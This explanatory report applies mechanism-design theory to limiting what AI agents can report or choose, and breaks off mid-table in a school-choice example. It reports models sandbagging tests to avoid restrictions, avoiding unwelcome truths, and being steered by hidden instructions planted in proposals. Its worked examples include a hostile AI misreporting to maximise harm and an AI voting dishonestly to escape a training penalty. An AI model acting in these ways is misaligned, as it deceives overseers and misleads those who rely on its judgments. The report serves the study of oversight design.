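# Narrowing what AI agents can report or choose as a defense against strategic manipulation

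## The question and the terms it needs

People who hand work to AI agents often cannot tell what those agents are trying to achieve. One response is to limit what an agent may say or do, so that even an agent with the wrong aims has little to gain by misleading anyone. Economists worked out much of the theory of such limits for voters, bidders, and subordinates who know more than their superiors. Researchers have only recently begun to ask how much of that theory applies to AI systems, and how much information is lost when agents are limited in this way.

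The number of competitive grant applications in the UK has nearly doubled since 2017, and the share that win money has fallen from 36% to 19%, according to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026). The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to sort proposals. Two human experts look quickly at the lowest-scoring proposals, and any that both experts also consider weak get no full review, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026).

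Suppose a funder goes further and lets an AI's verdict on twenty proposals decide where the money goes. It could ask for a free-form written report on each proposal, a score from 1 to 6, a yes or no, or a ranking of the whole batch. The written report leaves the most room for manipulation, since an AI that favors some applicants can dwell on a proposal's strengths and leave out a fatal flaw. A score removes the argument, and a yes or no also removes most of the scale. But the number of possible messages is a poor guide to how much a limit protects. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to rank twenty proposals and only about 3.7 quadrillion ways to score them from 1 to 6. Yet if the funder pays for the top five, no ranking can get a sixth proposal funded, whereas generous scores or a string of yeses could.

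### The vocabulary

The *designer* is whoever sets the rules and wants a good outcome, here the funder. The *agent* is the AI system that reports or acts under those rules (in the older literature, a person). The *outcome* is what finally happens, here which projects get money and how much. The agent's *objective* is whatever its choices promote, and the designer may not know it.

A *mechanism* is a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand turns the messages into an outcome. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced this definition in 1960, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, adapt it to AI agents that act as well as report. Their mechanism has four parts: a set of inputs the agent can send (the *message space*), a set of replies, a rule that picks a reply for each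 input, and a schedule that attaches a reward to each action. A reward of minus infinity means the action is prohibited. Because the agent both reports and acts, the designer needs it to report honestly and act obediently, and must also deter it from misreporting first and then disobeying.

Rules can produce fair outcomes without good intentions. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) imagine two AI agents that each want as much cake as possible and a human who wants an even split. If one agent cuts and the other chooses first, the cutter's best move is to cut evenly, though neither agent's goal has changed. But the rule works because the human knows that both agents are greedy, and it would fail if the cutter liked lopsided slices for their own sake.

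*Narrowing* is any reduction of the message space, the permitted actions or the number of moves. It comes in several forms:

- **Fewer messages.** The agent may answer yes or no where it could have written a page.
- **Fewer permitted actions.** This applies when the agent does things itself, for instance when it pays out grants and the designer caps the size of each payment.
- **A single move.** The agent picks once from a list and is done, with no later round in which it must respond to what others did.
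- **Fixed totals.** Over many decisions the designer sets how often each answer occurs, say five grants in twenty, and the agent decides only where they go. Any one proposal can still get a yes, but not all of them can.

A designer who can commit to a rule could get much the same protection from a long report by ignoring most of it. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the *revelation principle*, which says that if some mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, a mechanism that asks the agent for everything about itself can produce the same outcome, with honesty and obedience optimal for the agent. A short form therefore protects only by making the outcome depend on less of the agent's information. The form still matters in practice, because a reader may find it hard to disregard a persuasive report after reading it, and a yes-or-no box prevents the agent from submitting one.

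### Why an agent departs from honest play

The most discussed reason is that the agent has a different goal. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the asker. If a model with this tendency reviewed grants and could choose which weaknesses to discuss, it might go easy on a proposal without writing anything false. There is also evidence that models misreport when doing so benefits them, for instance by underperforming on a test when they learn that a high score will bring restrictions.

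An agent can also share the designer's aims but misjudge the rules. Suppose it believes that the funder averages its score with those of two harsh human reviewers. It may then give a 6 to a proposal it thinks deserves a 5, to pull the average up. If the funder in fact uses only the AI's score, the exaggeration helps nobody. Some departures involve no plan at all. Wang and colleagues found that several models had large position biases, meaning they tended to pick an option because of where it stood in the pair.

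Finally, a third party may have steered the agent. Applicants write the proposals and can hide instructions in them for whatever system reads them. Evidence of this comes mostly from scientific peer review, where a controlled experiment in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) showed that current models remain susceptible. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), authors can also substantially raise the score an AI gives their paper without hidden text, by rephrasing and repackaging it.

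In a comparison of AI review systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AgentReview's scores hardly changed when researchers planted manipulative content in the papers. This is probably because AgentReview gives most papers a score between 4 and 6, regardless of the paper. Scores that vary so little are hard to manipulate, but they also give an editor little information. Any test of a narrow format therefore has to measure both its resistance to manipulation and how informative its outputs are.

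Each limit addresses only some of these problems. Allowing only a yes-or-no answer reduces what a biased agent can achieve on one proposal, but it doesn't make a hidden instruction to approve any less effective. Reducing play to a single move mainly helps an agent that would otherwise misjudge what comes later. Caps and quotas limit the total damage whatever its cause, though a steered agent can still give one of the five grants to the applicant who steered it.

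### What "unknown objective" can mean

The phrase covers assumptions of very different strength, and results proved under one of them often fail under another.

In the mildest version, the designer knows what kind of preference the agent has but not the details. For example, a funder might know that a reviewer wants every award to be somewhat larger than the funder would choose, but not how much larger. A stronger version allows any preference over outcomes. In Bergemann and colleagues' general framework, the agent's payoff may be any function of the action and the facts, and the designer has only beliefs about which function it is. A designer without even those beliefs may choose the rules that do best against the least favorable objective the agent might have, which is called *worst-case* or *max-min* design. Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) applied this approach to a principal who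 hands many decisions to one agent, and found that rankings, budgets and quotas can be the best such rules.

In the harshest version, the agent wants whatever is worst for the designer. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, give the example of a risky treatment that 40% of patients need. The designer gains 1 for each patient rightly treated, loses 1 for each wrongly treated, and without further information treats nobody and gets 0. An AI then reports how the need for treatment relates to an attribute that splits the patients 40 to 60. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need and the AI reports this, the designer averages 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI can instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie, treats the larger group, and averages −0.6.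 In their model, the designer limits this harm by limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of all patients, the AI can cause mistreatment of at most that 1%.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser who is truthful with a known probability and otherwise sends whatever message does the most harm. When the user can only accept or reject and has no information of their own, the best rule is almost always to follow the advice completely or ignore it, and the advice is useless if the adviser is less than 50% likely to be truthful. With many possible states of the world, the minimum probability at which advice is useful can be far lower, in some cases one divided by the number of states.

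Assuming outright opposition is cautious, but the assumption is probably false for most systems. A reviewer that is lenient toward applicants does not want the funder's worst outcome, and rules designed to withstand an adversary discard information that this reviewer would have reported honestly.

All of this presupposes that an AI system has preferences in some sense. Bergemann and colleagues offer a literal reading, in which preferences are whatever training has reinforced, and a more modest one that economists call *revealed preference*. In the modest reading, a system prefers one thing to another if itチooses in a stable pattern, as if it were maximizing some quantity, which implies nothing about feelings or inner goals. This reading applies only if choices are reasonably consistent, and Wang and colleagues found that both the consistency and the strength of preferences rise with a model's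 capability.

However, it does not allow a designer to assume that preferences carry over from one setting to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high, or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. A designer who narrows what an agent can report or choose should therefore observe what the agent chooses under the actual rules and prompt, rather than infer it from a questionnaire.

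Researchers do not yet know whether a narrower format can draw more information out of a hostile agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, includes this question in its research agenda. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute asks whether people who know that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them can make it optimal for the AI to send more information, "for example, by limiting the form the message has to take". It also asks how far the answer depends on assumptions such as perfect rationality and a single dimension of disagreement.

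### A running model

From here on, this report uses a single numerical case to compare limits on one scale. The case comes from the examples in Bergemann and colleagues, who call it deliberately stylized.

Let *t* be the right action, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In the grant case, *t* could be the share of the requested budget that a project merits. The agent knows *t* exactly, but the designer does not know it. If the action taken is *a*, the designer loses (*a* − *t*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent wants the action to be *t* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*, and it loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². An agent with *b* = 0 wants what the designer wants. The action can be any number, so a biased agent can award more than the applicant asked for.

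A designer who does without the agent must choose the same action for every project. The average loss from a fixed action *a* is 1/12 + (*a* − 1/2)², which is smallest at *a* = 1/2, where it equals 1/12, or about 0.083. If the designer gives the agent full freedom, the agent chooses *t* + *b* and the designer loses *b*². Full freedom is better than the best fixed action as long as the bias *b* is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.29.

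In the running example, *b* is either 0 or 0.4, with equal chance, and only the agent knows which. Giving the agent full freedom then leads to a loss of 0 half the time and 0.16 the other half. The average loss is 0.08, which is barely better than not using the agent at all.

A designer who could see the bias would let the unbiased agent choose freely and impose the fixed action on the biased one, for an average loss of about 0.042. Asking agents whether they are biased will not achieve this, because an agent with *b* = 0.4 will claim to be unbiased. Judged by its own preferences, it loses nothing when it chooses freely and about 0.243 under the fixed action.

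The model assumes that the agent has perfect skill, meaning it observes *t* exactly, to isolate the part of the loss that comes from the agent's preferences. No real reviewer is this accurate. Sandström and Thelwall compared language models' scores for 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994 with the experts' scores and found an average correlation of only 0.22. Stronger systems may well do better, because the study used medium-sized language models and old applications.

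These numbers depend heavily on the kind of objective the agent has. With awards still limited to between 0 and 1, an agent that wants to maximize the designer's loss will fully fund every project that merits less than half its budget and give nothing to the rest. The average loss is then 7/12, about 0.58. With this agent in place of the biased one, full freedom would beat the fixed action only if the chance of getting the unbiased agent exceeded 6/7, or about 86%.

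## Strategy-proofness, or honesty whatever the agent wants

A designer who cannot find out what an agent wants would like rules under which the agent reports honestly anyway. The strictest such standard is *strategy-proofness*. Suppose each agent reports its preferences and a rule *f* turns the reports into an outcome. Let *r* be one agent's true preferences, *r′* any other report it could make, and *s* everyone else's reports. The rule is strategy-proof if, for every agent and every *r*, *r′* and *s*, the agent likes *f*(*r*, *s*) at least as much as *f*(*r′*, *s*). *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) gives essentially this definition. Game theorists call a strategy *dominant* if it does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do, so a strategy-proof rule makes honesty dominant, and the agent gains nothing by guessing what the others will report.

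Strategy-proofness makes an agent honest about its preferences, but this does not make its report useful. In the running model, giving the agent full freedom is trivially strategy-proof, yet an agent with a bias of 0.4 still causes the designer a loss of 0.16. Strategy-proofness only stops the agent from misreporting tactically on top of its bias, which matters most when a designer combines reports from several agents.

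### The second-price auction

In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the item is worth $60 to a bidder. There are three cases, depending on the highest rival bid.

- **Below $60, say $40.** An honest bid wins at $40, for a profit of $20. Any other bid above $40 does the same, and a bid below $40 throws the $20 away.
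- **Above $60, say $80.** An honest bid loses, for a profit of zero. Any other bid below $80 also loses, and a bid above $80 wins at a loss of $20.
- **Exactly $60.** The profit is zero whether the bidder wins or loses.

The same argument works for any value *v* and highest rival bid *h*. Winning is worth *v* − *h* regardless of the winning bid, and an honest bid wins when *v* − *h* is positive and loses when it is negative.

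If winners paid their own bids, honesty would be a poor strategy. Against a rival bid of $40, a bidder who values the item at $60 would gain nothing by bidding $60 but would gain $19 by bidding $41.

A dominant strategy helps only if the agent finds it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions among language models, with values up to $49. The four older models in their main comparison bid $0.50 to $5.30 too low on average. They did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay or leave.

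### Menus

The auction is an example of a general principle. An agent's menu is the set of outcomes it can bring about by changing its report while the others' reports stay fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each agent the outcome it likes best on its menu. Basteck and Lojkine credit this to the economist Peter Hammond, in 1979. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Hammond's result was for large economies, where no single agent affects what the others can get. With a finite number of agents, each agent's menu depends on what the others report.

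The proof is short. If an honest report gets an agent the best item on its menu, no other report can get it anything it likes more. If an honest report gets it an item it likes less, some other report would get it the best one, so honesty is not optimal.

In the second-price auction with a rival bid of $40, the bidder's menu has two options, getting nothing or getting the item for $40, and the bidder cannot change that price. When winners pay their own bids, the bidder can get the item at any price above $40, so an honest bid of $60 means paying more than necessary. Auction theorists call the general version of this idea the taxation principle. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) explains that in a truthful auction, the price may depend on what a bidder receives and on the others' reports, but the bidder's own report can affect the price only by changing what it receives.

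Shortening the list of allowed bids doesn't help and can do harm. Suppose bidders in the second-price auction may bid only $0, $25, $50, $75 or $100, and a coin toss settles ties. The bidder with a value of $60 must choose between rounding down and rounding up. If the rival bids $50, a bid of $75 wins for certain and makes $10, while a bid of $50 wins half the time and makes $5 on average. If the rival bids $75, a bid of $50 loses and costs nothing, while a bid of $75 loses $7.50 on average. No bid is best in both situations, so the bidder has to guess what the rival will bid. A fixed order of priority for ties would restore a dominant strategy without adding any allowed bids.

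Basteck and Lojkine compare strategy-proof rules in settings where any outcome could be an agent's favorite. One rule leaves the agent at least as well off as another in every situation exactly when its menus always contain everything on the other rule's menus. Removing items from a menu therefore never benefits the agent, and a designer does it for other reasons, such as a conflict between the agent's aims and the designer's.

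### One-name ballots and Gibbard's theorem

Suppose nine reviewers must pick one of three projects. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. Each reviewer writes down one name, and the project with the most votes wins. If all the reviewers name their true favorite, A wins with four votes to three for B and two for C. But the last two reviewers prefer B to A, and if they both name B instead, B wins five votes to four.

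Strategy-proofness is defined in terms of one agent changing its report at a time, and a single switch from C to B only produces a tie. Suppose ties go to the project that comes first in the alphabet. Once one of the two agents has named B, the other faces a menu of A and B. It prefers B to A, but its honest vote for C elects A, and the ballot gives it no way to report that preference.

A longer ballot would have room for it, but an agent would then gain by misreporting in some other situation. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem applies when agents may have any preferences over the outcomes, chance plays no part, and the rule always selects a single outcome. Under these conditions, any strategy-proof rule either allows at most two outcomes or has a dictator, an agent who can obtain any of the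 possible outcomes whatever the others do.

Gibbard's version is more general and is the one that matters for narrowing. It covers *game forms*, which are any schemes whose outcome depends on what the participants do. A move in a game form can be a page of free text or the press of a button. A game form doesn't define which moves are honest, so Gibbard asked whether every agent has a dominant move whatever its preferences. With three or more possible outcomes, this happens only if there is a dictator.

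The lecture slides *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) outline the proof. Suppose every agent always has a dominant move. Then a machine could take each agent's ranking and make the dominant move for it, and the result would be a strategy-proof voting rule on rankings. Gibbard used Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to show that such a rule has a dictator, who is also a dictator in the original game.

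Restricting the message space of a game form produces another game form, so the theorem still applies. Suppose two reviewers each vote yes or no on funding a project. Two yes votes bring full funding, one brings half, and none brings nothing. A reviewer who thinks the project deserves half should vote no if the other votes yes, and yes if the other votes no. The reviewer therefore still has to guess the other's vote, even though two messages are the fewest that can convey any information.

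Limiting agents to very few messages rules out even a dictatorship, because a dictator needs at least one message for each outcome it can impose. If a scheme has three or more possible outcomes and every agent has fewer messages than there are outcomes, then by Gibbard's theorem the scheme cannot be strategy-proof for unrestricted preferences.

How easily an agent can exploit a one-name ballot depends on what it knows about the other ballots. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, counts how many other ballots an agent must know before it can misreport with some chance of gain and no risk of loss. In the nine-reviewer case, suppose a reviewer ranks the projects C, B, A and knows that four others have named A and one has named B. C can at most tie A at four votes, and A wins that tie. Naming B therefore can't make the outcome worse for the reviewer, and it elects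 B if the three remaining reviewers also name B.

No rule of this general type can raise the requirement above five known ballots out of eight. Yoshimura considers one-name rules that treat voters alike, elect any unanimous choice, and never drop a winner because it has gained a vote. With nine voters, every such rule allows a risk-free misreport in some situation where the agent knows five other ballots or fewer. The protection may be weaker for AI agents, since copies of one model might predict one another's votes fairly well.

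Reducing the number of situations in which manipulation helps a voter can also make manipulation safer. One rule keeps the status quo unless every voter names the same alternative. When there are more voters than alternatives, it has the fewest manipulable situations of any rule that asks each voter for one name, treats voters alike, and can elect every alternative. But suppose a voter prefers Q to the status quo and likes another alternative best. If it learns that one other voter has named Q, it knows that its favorite cannot win, so it can name Q without risk.

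### What the theorem leaves open

A designer can drop any of the theorem's conditions, or accept only two outcomes.

**Two outcomes.** If the nine reviewers choose between A and B by majority, B wins by five votes to four, and no reviewer can gain by voting for the project they like less. A reviewer's vote matters only when the other eight are evenly split, and then the project they vote for wins. However, much of the power passes to whoever draws up the shortlist. If the shortlist were A and C, A would win by seven votes to two.

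Even with only two outcomes, a voting rule is strategy-proof only if an extra vote for an option never counts against it. The LessWrong post *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* gives the example of a committee that paints a shed red if an odd number of members vote for red. A member who wants red may then have to vote for blue to get it.

Yes-or-no votes can also produce more than two outcomes. If reviewers vote yes or no on each of twenty proposals and the five with the most yeses get grants, there are 15,504 possible sets of winners. A reviewer who likes two proposals near the cutoff may vote against the weaker one to help the stronger.

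Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes two strategy-proof lotteries. The first draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome alone, so the voter should name its true favorite. The second draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. With the nine reviewers, the first lottery elects A with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9, although seven of the nine rank C last. The second elects B with probability 2/3 and A with 1/3.

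Gibbard proved that when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a mixture of two kinds of scheme. In one kind, only one voter can affect the outcome, and in the other, only two fixed alternatives can win. Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. A designer worried about a hostile agent might still accept one of them, the random ballot, which draws one voter's ballot at random and elects its first choice. One hostile agent among nine would then decide the outcome only one time in nine, and it couldn't raise that share by voting strategically.

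**Restricted preferences.** Sometimes the designer can rule out most preferences in advance. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the outcomes lie on a line, such as possible sizes of a grant, and each agent has one favorite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) studies rules in which each agent reports only its peak. If such a rule is strategy-proof, treats agents alike, and never picks an outcome when everyone prefers another, it must take the median of the reported peaks and some fixed extra ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than agents.

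Suppose three agents have peaks at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the median is 0.5. By changing its report, the agent at 0.9 can move the median anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. It prefers 0.5 to the rest of that range, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If the designer averaged the reports instead, honest reports would give 0.53, but the same agent could report 2.0 and get 0.9.

Single-peaked preferences are the clearest case in which a short report loses nothing. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, explains why. When a menu is an unbroken interval, the agent's best option depends only on its peak. It is the peak itself or, if the peak is outside the interval, the nearest end. If the permitted outcomes have a gap, the peak may not be enough. For example, if a designer allows only full funding or none, an agent whose ideal grant is half the request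 may prefer either one. Its peak does not reveal which, so the designer needs to ask for that preference too.

In the running model, an agent's preferences are single-peaked at *t* + *b*. Suppose the designer consults three agents instead of one, each independently having a bias of 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. The designer's average loss then depends on how it combines their reports:

| Action taken | Is honesty dominant? | Average loss |
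|---|---|---|
| Peak of an agent chosen at random | Yes | 0.08 |
| Median peak | Yes | 0.08 |
| Average peak | No | 0.053 if all report honestly |
| Lowest peak | Yes | 0.02 |

The median does no better than a single agent, because half the time at least two of the three agents are biased. Averaging would do better with honest reports, but agents with different peaks would exaggerate in opposite directions without limit. Taking the lowest peak is the same as adding two fixed ballots at 0 and taking the median. It fails only when all three agents are biased, which happens one time in eight. It even beats the 0.042 that a designer could get with one agent by seeing its bias. But it depends on knowing that any bias is upward, and on the biases being independent. Three copies of one model would probably share a bias, and then every rule in the table gives 0.08.

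The median no longer protects against misreporting when preferences have more than one peak. Suppose three agents are deciding how much of a telescope to fund, and half a telescope is useless. One agent likes full funding best, no funding second and half funding least. The other two report 0 and 0.5. If the first agent honestly reports 1, the median is 0.5, its worst outcome. If it reports 0, the median is 0, which it prefers. Single-peaked preferences also protect against joint misreports by groups, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). But a designer who knows little about an agent's objective may have no grounds for assuming that its preferences are single-peaked.

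### Objectives that reach beyond the agent's own outcome

The second-price auction has many possible outcomes and no dictator. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply to it because the proof that honest bidding is best assumes each bidder cares only about whether it gets the item and what it pays. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes this assumption explicit by stating Vickrey's theorem for a player who is "selfish and greedy". *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) defines a truthful auction as one where honest bidding is best for a bidder that maximizes profit.

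The premise can fail in real auctions. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and Cellcom's chief executive complained that the others had chosen "to hurt us". *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025), which reports the complaint, argues that spite is natural when bidders go on competing after the auction ends.

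Suppose an item is worth $60 to one bidder and $100 to a rival, who bids honestly. If the first bidder honestly bids $60, it loses and the rival makes a profit of $40. If it bids $99, it still loses, but the rival now pays $99 and makes only $1. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) models spite by defining a bidder's payoff as its own weighted profit minus its rivals' weighted profit. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the losing bidder's payoff is −8 if it bids honestly and −0.2 if it bids $99.

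The higher bid is not dominant either. If the rival valued the item at $90 and bid that amount, a bid of $99 would win at a loss of $30, worth −24 to the spiteful bidder, while an honest bid would be worth −6. The spiteful bidder therefore has no dominant strategy and has to guess the rival's bid.

If a bidder cares what the rival pays, the menu principle still holds, but the menu is larger. It contains the item at a price equal to the rival's bid, and also "nothing, and the rival pays *p*" for every *p* below that bid, where the bidder's own bid sets *p*. Basteck and Lojkine call an agent's influence over outcomes relevant to itself its freedom, and its influence over outcomes relevant to others its power over them. The second-price rule gives losing bidders power over the winner, and the usual proof of strategy-proofness assumes that they don't want to use it.

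Removing that power severely limits how an auction can work. Aradhye and colleagues study bidders who put their own profit first and hurt rivals only when doing so doesn't reduce that profit. Among auctions in which an honest bidder never loses money, only one type keeps honesty optimal for these bidders. In that type, the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a price set in advance, and the first to accept gets the item. If the seller also insists on treating bidders alike, or on never selling to anyone but the highest bidder, the only auction left is one that never sells the item.

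Even fixed prices fail when a bidder is willing to lose money to hurt a rival. Suppose a bidder with a value of $45 gets the first offer, at $50, and knows that a rival with a value of $100 would get the next, at $40. With the same weights, buying at a loss of $5 is worth −4 to the bidder, and letting the rival make $60 is worth −12, so the bidder buys even though the price is above its value.

An AI agent might care about consequences beyond the decision itself, such as how developers will later train it or whether they will keep it in use. Suppose an AI and two humans decide by majority whether to fund a proposal. Rejection is worth 1 to the AI, funding is worth 0, and the AI expects a penalty worth 0.5 in later training whenever its vote differs from the final decision. It thinks there is a 90% chance that both humans will vote yes and a 10% chance that they will split. Voting no honestly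 is then worth −0.35 on average, while voting yes dishonestly is worth 0. Majority voting is strategy-proof for the two outcomes the designer considered, but the AI is weighing four, because each decision can come with or without a penalty.

Evidence that current models act on such considerations is mixed. Some models underperform on tests to avoid restrictions, but those in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions did no better work for outcomes they preferred. A designer can try to remove the problem by keeping votes out of training and deployment decisions, but that helps only if the agent believes the votes will stay out.

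### Weak and strict incentives

A losing bidder could act on spite in the second-price auction because changing its bid doesn't affect its own payoff as long as it still loses. If a rival bids $100, a bidder who values the item at $60 earns zero from any bid below $100. Bidding $60 is optimal, but so is every other bid below $100. The incentive to be honest is therefore *weak*, meaning that no misreport does better than honesty but some do equally well. Under a *strictly* strategy-proof rule, every misreport does worse.

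Weak incentives are common in voting too. If the other eight reviewers in the majority vote each vote as if tossing a coin, they split evenly about 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, the ninth reviewer's vote doesn't change the result. An AI that habitually picks the first option listed, or the one its user seems to favor, can then do so without getting a result it likes less.

Weak incentives also leave room for bad equilibria. Suppose that in a second-price auction all values are below $100, one bidder always bids $150, and everyone else always bids zero. No bidder can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs, yet the item goes to the same bidder even when others value it far more. Escudé and Sinander (2018), in *Strict strategy-proofness*, show that a small change can remove such equilibria. A strict incentive requires that a higher report always raise an agent's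 chance of winning and that payments follow a standard formula that keeps honesty optimal. The second-price rule fails the first requirement because the chance of winning jumps from zero to one at the highest rival bid and doesn't change anywhere else.

Their remedy is to run the ordinary auction most of the time and occasionally hold a lottery in which each bidder's chance is proportional to its report, adjusting the payments to match. They prove that an arbitrarily small change to the auction is enough to make honesty strictly better than lying. The same approach works for a vote between two options if the designer occasionally draws one ballot at random and uses it to decide the result.

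The incentive can also be very small. Suppose the lottery replaces the auction 1% of the time, and a bidder with a value of $60 faces an honest rival with a value of $100. By the payment formula, bidding $99 has an expected cost of about two cents for the bidder, while the rival loses about $39. Two cents is enough to make an agent bid honestly if it is otherwise indifferent between the two bids, but a bidder that values each dollar of its rival's loss at even a tenth of a cent would still misreport.

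Before shortening a report, a designer needs to work out what an agent can affect by changing its answer, including outcomes for others and the agent's own future. A bidder in a second-price auction can name any amount without changing the price it would pay if it won, while even a yes-or-no vote can determine the size of an award or whether developers retrain the voter.

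## Shorter reports can remove manipulation or create it

In the second-price auction that allows only bids of $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100, a bidder with a value of $60 cannot report it exactly but still has a best bid if the tie rule is fixed. If the bidder wins all ties, a bid of $50 wins whenever the rival bids $50 or less and loses whenever the rival bids $75 or more, which is what the bidder wants. If the bidder loses all ties, a bid of $75 has the same effect. The bidder should therefore round down under the first rule and up under the second, and neither bid is a more truthful report of the $60 value.

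Game theorists call everything an agent knows privately, including its preferences, its *type*. When a report is too coarse to state an agent's exact type, honesty has to be defined some other way. A coarse report is safe from manipulation if each type has a message that is best whatever the other agents do. The designer can then work out which types would send each message. For example, a bid of $50 from a bidder who wins ties means that the bidder's value is between $50 and $75.

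A safe report can still be false in the ordinary sense. Suppose the designer in the running model asks whether *t* is above 1/2. The designer takes the action 0.75 if the agent answers "high" and 0.25 if it answers "low". An agent with a bias of 0.4 wants the action *t* + 0.4, so it answers "high" whenever *t* is above 0.1. The agent always has a best message, but that message is false for the 40% of projects with *t* between 0.1 and 1/2.

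### How deleting messages can help

The main theoretical argument for short reports is that removing messages can eliminate equilibria that are bad for the designer, as Milgrom (2010) showed in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and a game can have several.

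Search engines auction the ad positions on a results page. Suppose a page has two positions, and the upper one, which draws twice as many clicks, is worth $10 to advertiser A, $8 to B and $6 to C. The lower one is worth half as much to each. The search engine could ask for a separate bid on each position and run a second-price auction for the upper one, then another for the lower one among the remaining bidders. In one equilibrium, A bids $10 for the upper position and nothing for the lower, B bids $4 for the lower and nothing for the upper, and C bids nothing for either. A and B then get their positions for free. B would have to pay $10 to take the upper position, which is worth only $8 to B, and C would have to pay $4 to take the lower one, which is worth only $3 to C.

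Now suppose each advertiser submits a single number, which counts in full for the upper position and at half for the lower. B can no longer bid for the lower position without also bidding for the upper, which raises the price A pays. The search engine cannot end up with nothing, because if B and C both bid zero, whichever of them is left without a position could win the lower one by bidding a cent. Honest bids of $10, $8 and $6 are now an equilibrium, in which A pays $8 and B pays $3.

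Removing messages can also create equilibria, since an agent may keep its strategy only because the message that would have given it a better outcome is gone. Milgrom's condition for ruling this out is *outcome closure*. Suppose every agent but one uses the short form. Outcome closure holds if the remaining agent can use a permitted message to get, at least very nearly, any outcome it could get with a deleted one. In the example, when A bids $10 and C bids $6 on the short form, B can get the upper position for $10, the lower one for $3, or nothing. Submitting two numbers would not add to these options.

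Outcome closure ensures that every equilibrium of the short form is also an equilibrium of the long form. If one were not, some agent could gain by sending a deleted message while the others kept to their short-form messages. By outcome closure, a permitted message would do as well, so the agent could also gain on the short form, which contradicts the assumption that it was in equilibrium. Milgrom (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, credits Eduardo Perez with the converse: if outcome closure fails, there are preferences for which the short form has an equilibrium that the long form lacks.

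This guarantee ensures that the worst equilibrium does not get worse, but good equilibria may disappear along with bad ones. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) points out this limit and also constructs a case in which the search engine earns almost nothing in one equilibrium, even with the single bid. The case has three advertisers and three positions, so even the lowest bidder gets one.

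The effect of shorter reports also depends on what the agents know about one another. In the ad auction, the advertisers need to know one another's values both to sustain the zero-revenue equilibrium and to find the good equilibrium on the short form. When bidders want bundles of items, the same knowledge reduces the number of bids they need. With twenty items there are more than a million bundles, and bidders who know nothing about their rivals may have to bid on all of them to reach an efficient outcome. Dütting and colleagues show that if bidders know one another's values, the number of bids they need grows only with the square of the number of bidders.

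### How short lists create guesswork

School admissions provide the best evidence against shortening. Each student submits a ranked list of schools, and each school has a fixed order of priority among students. *Deferred acceptance* then works as follows:

1. Each student applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
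2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority, and rejects the rest, including students it had kept earlier.
3. Step 2 repeats until no rejected student has a school left to try. The provisional places then become final.

The *Boston mechanism*, once used by that city's school district, instead makes every acceptance final immediately. A student rejected by their first choice can then compete only for leftover seats.

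Haeringer and Klijn (2008), in *Constrained School Choice*, give an example with three students and three schools, each with one seat. With names added, it looks like this:

| | Ana wants | Ben wants | Cara wants | Park's priority | Hill's priority | Lake's priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
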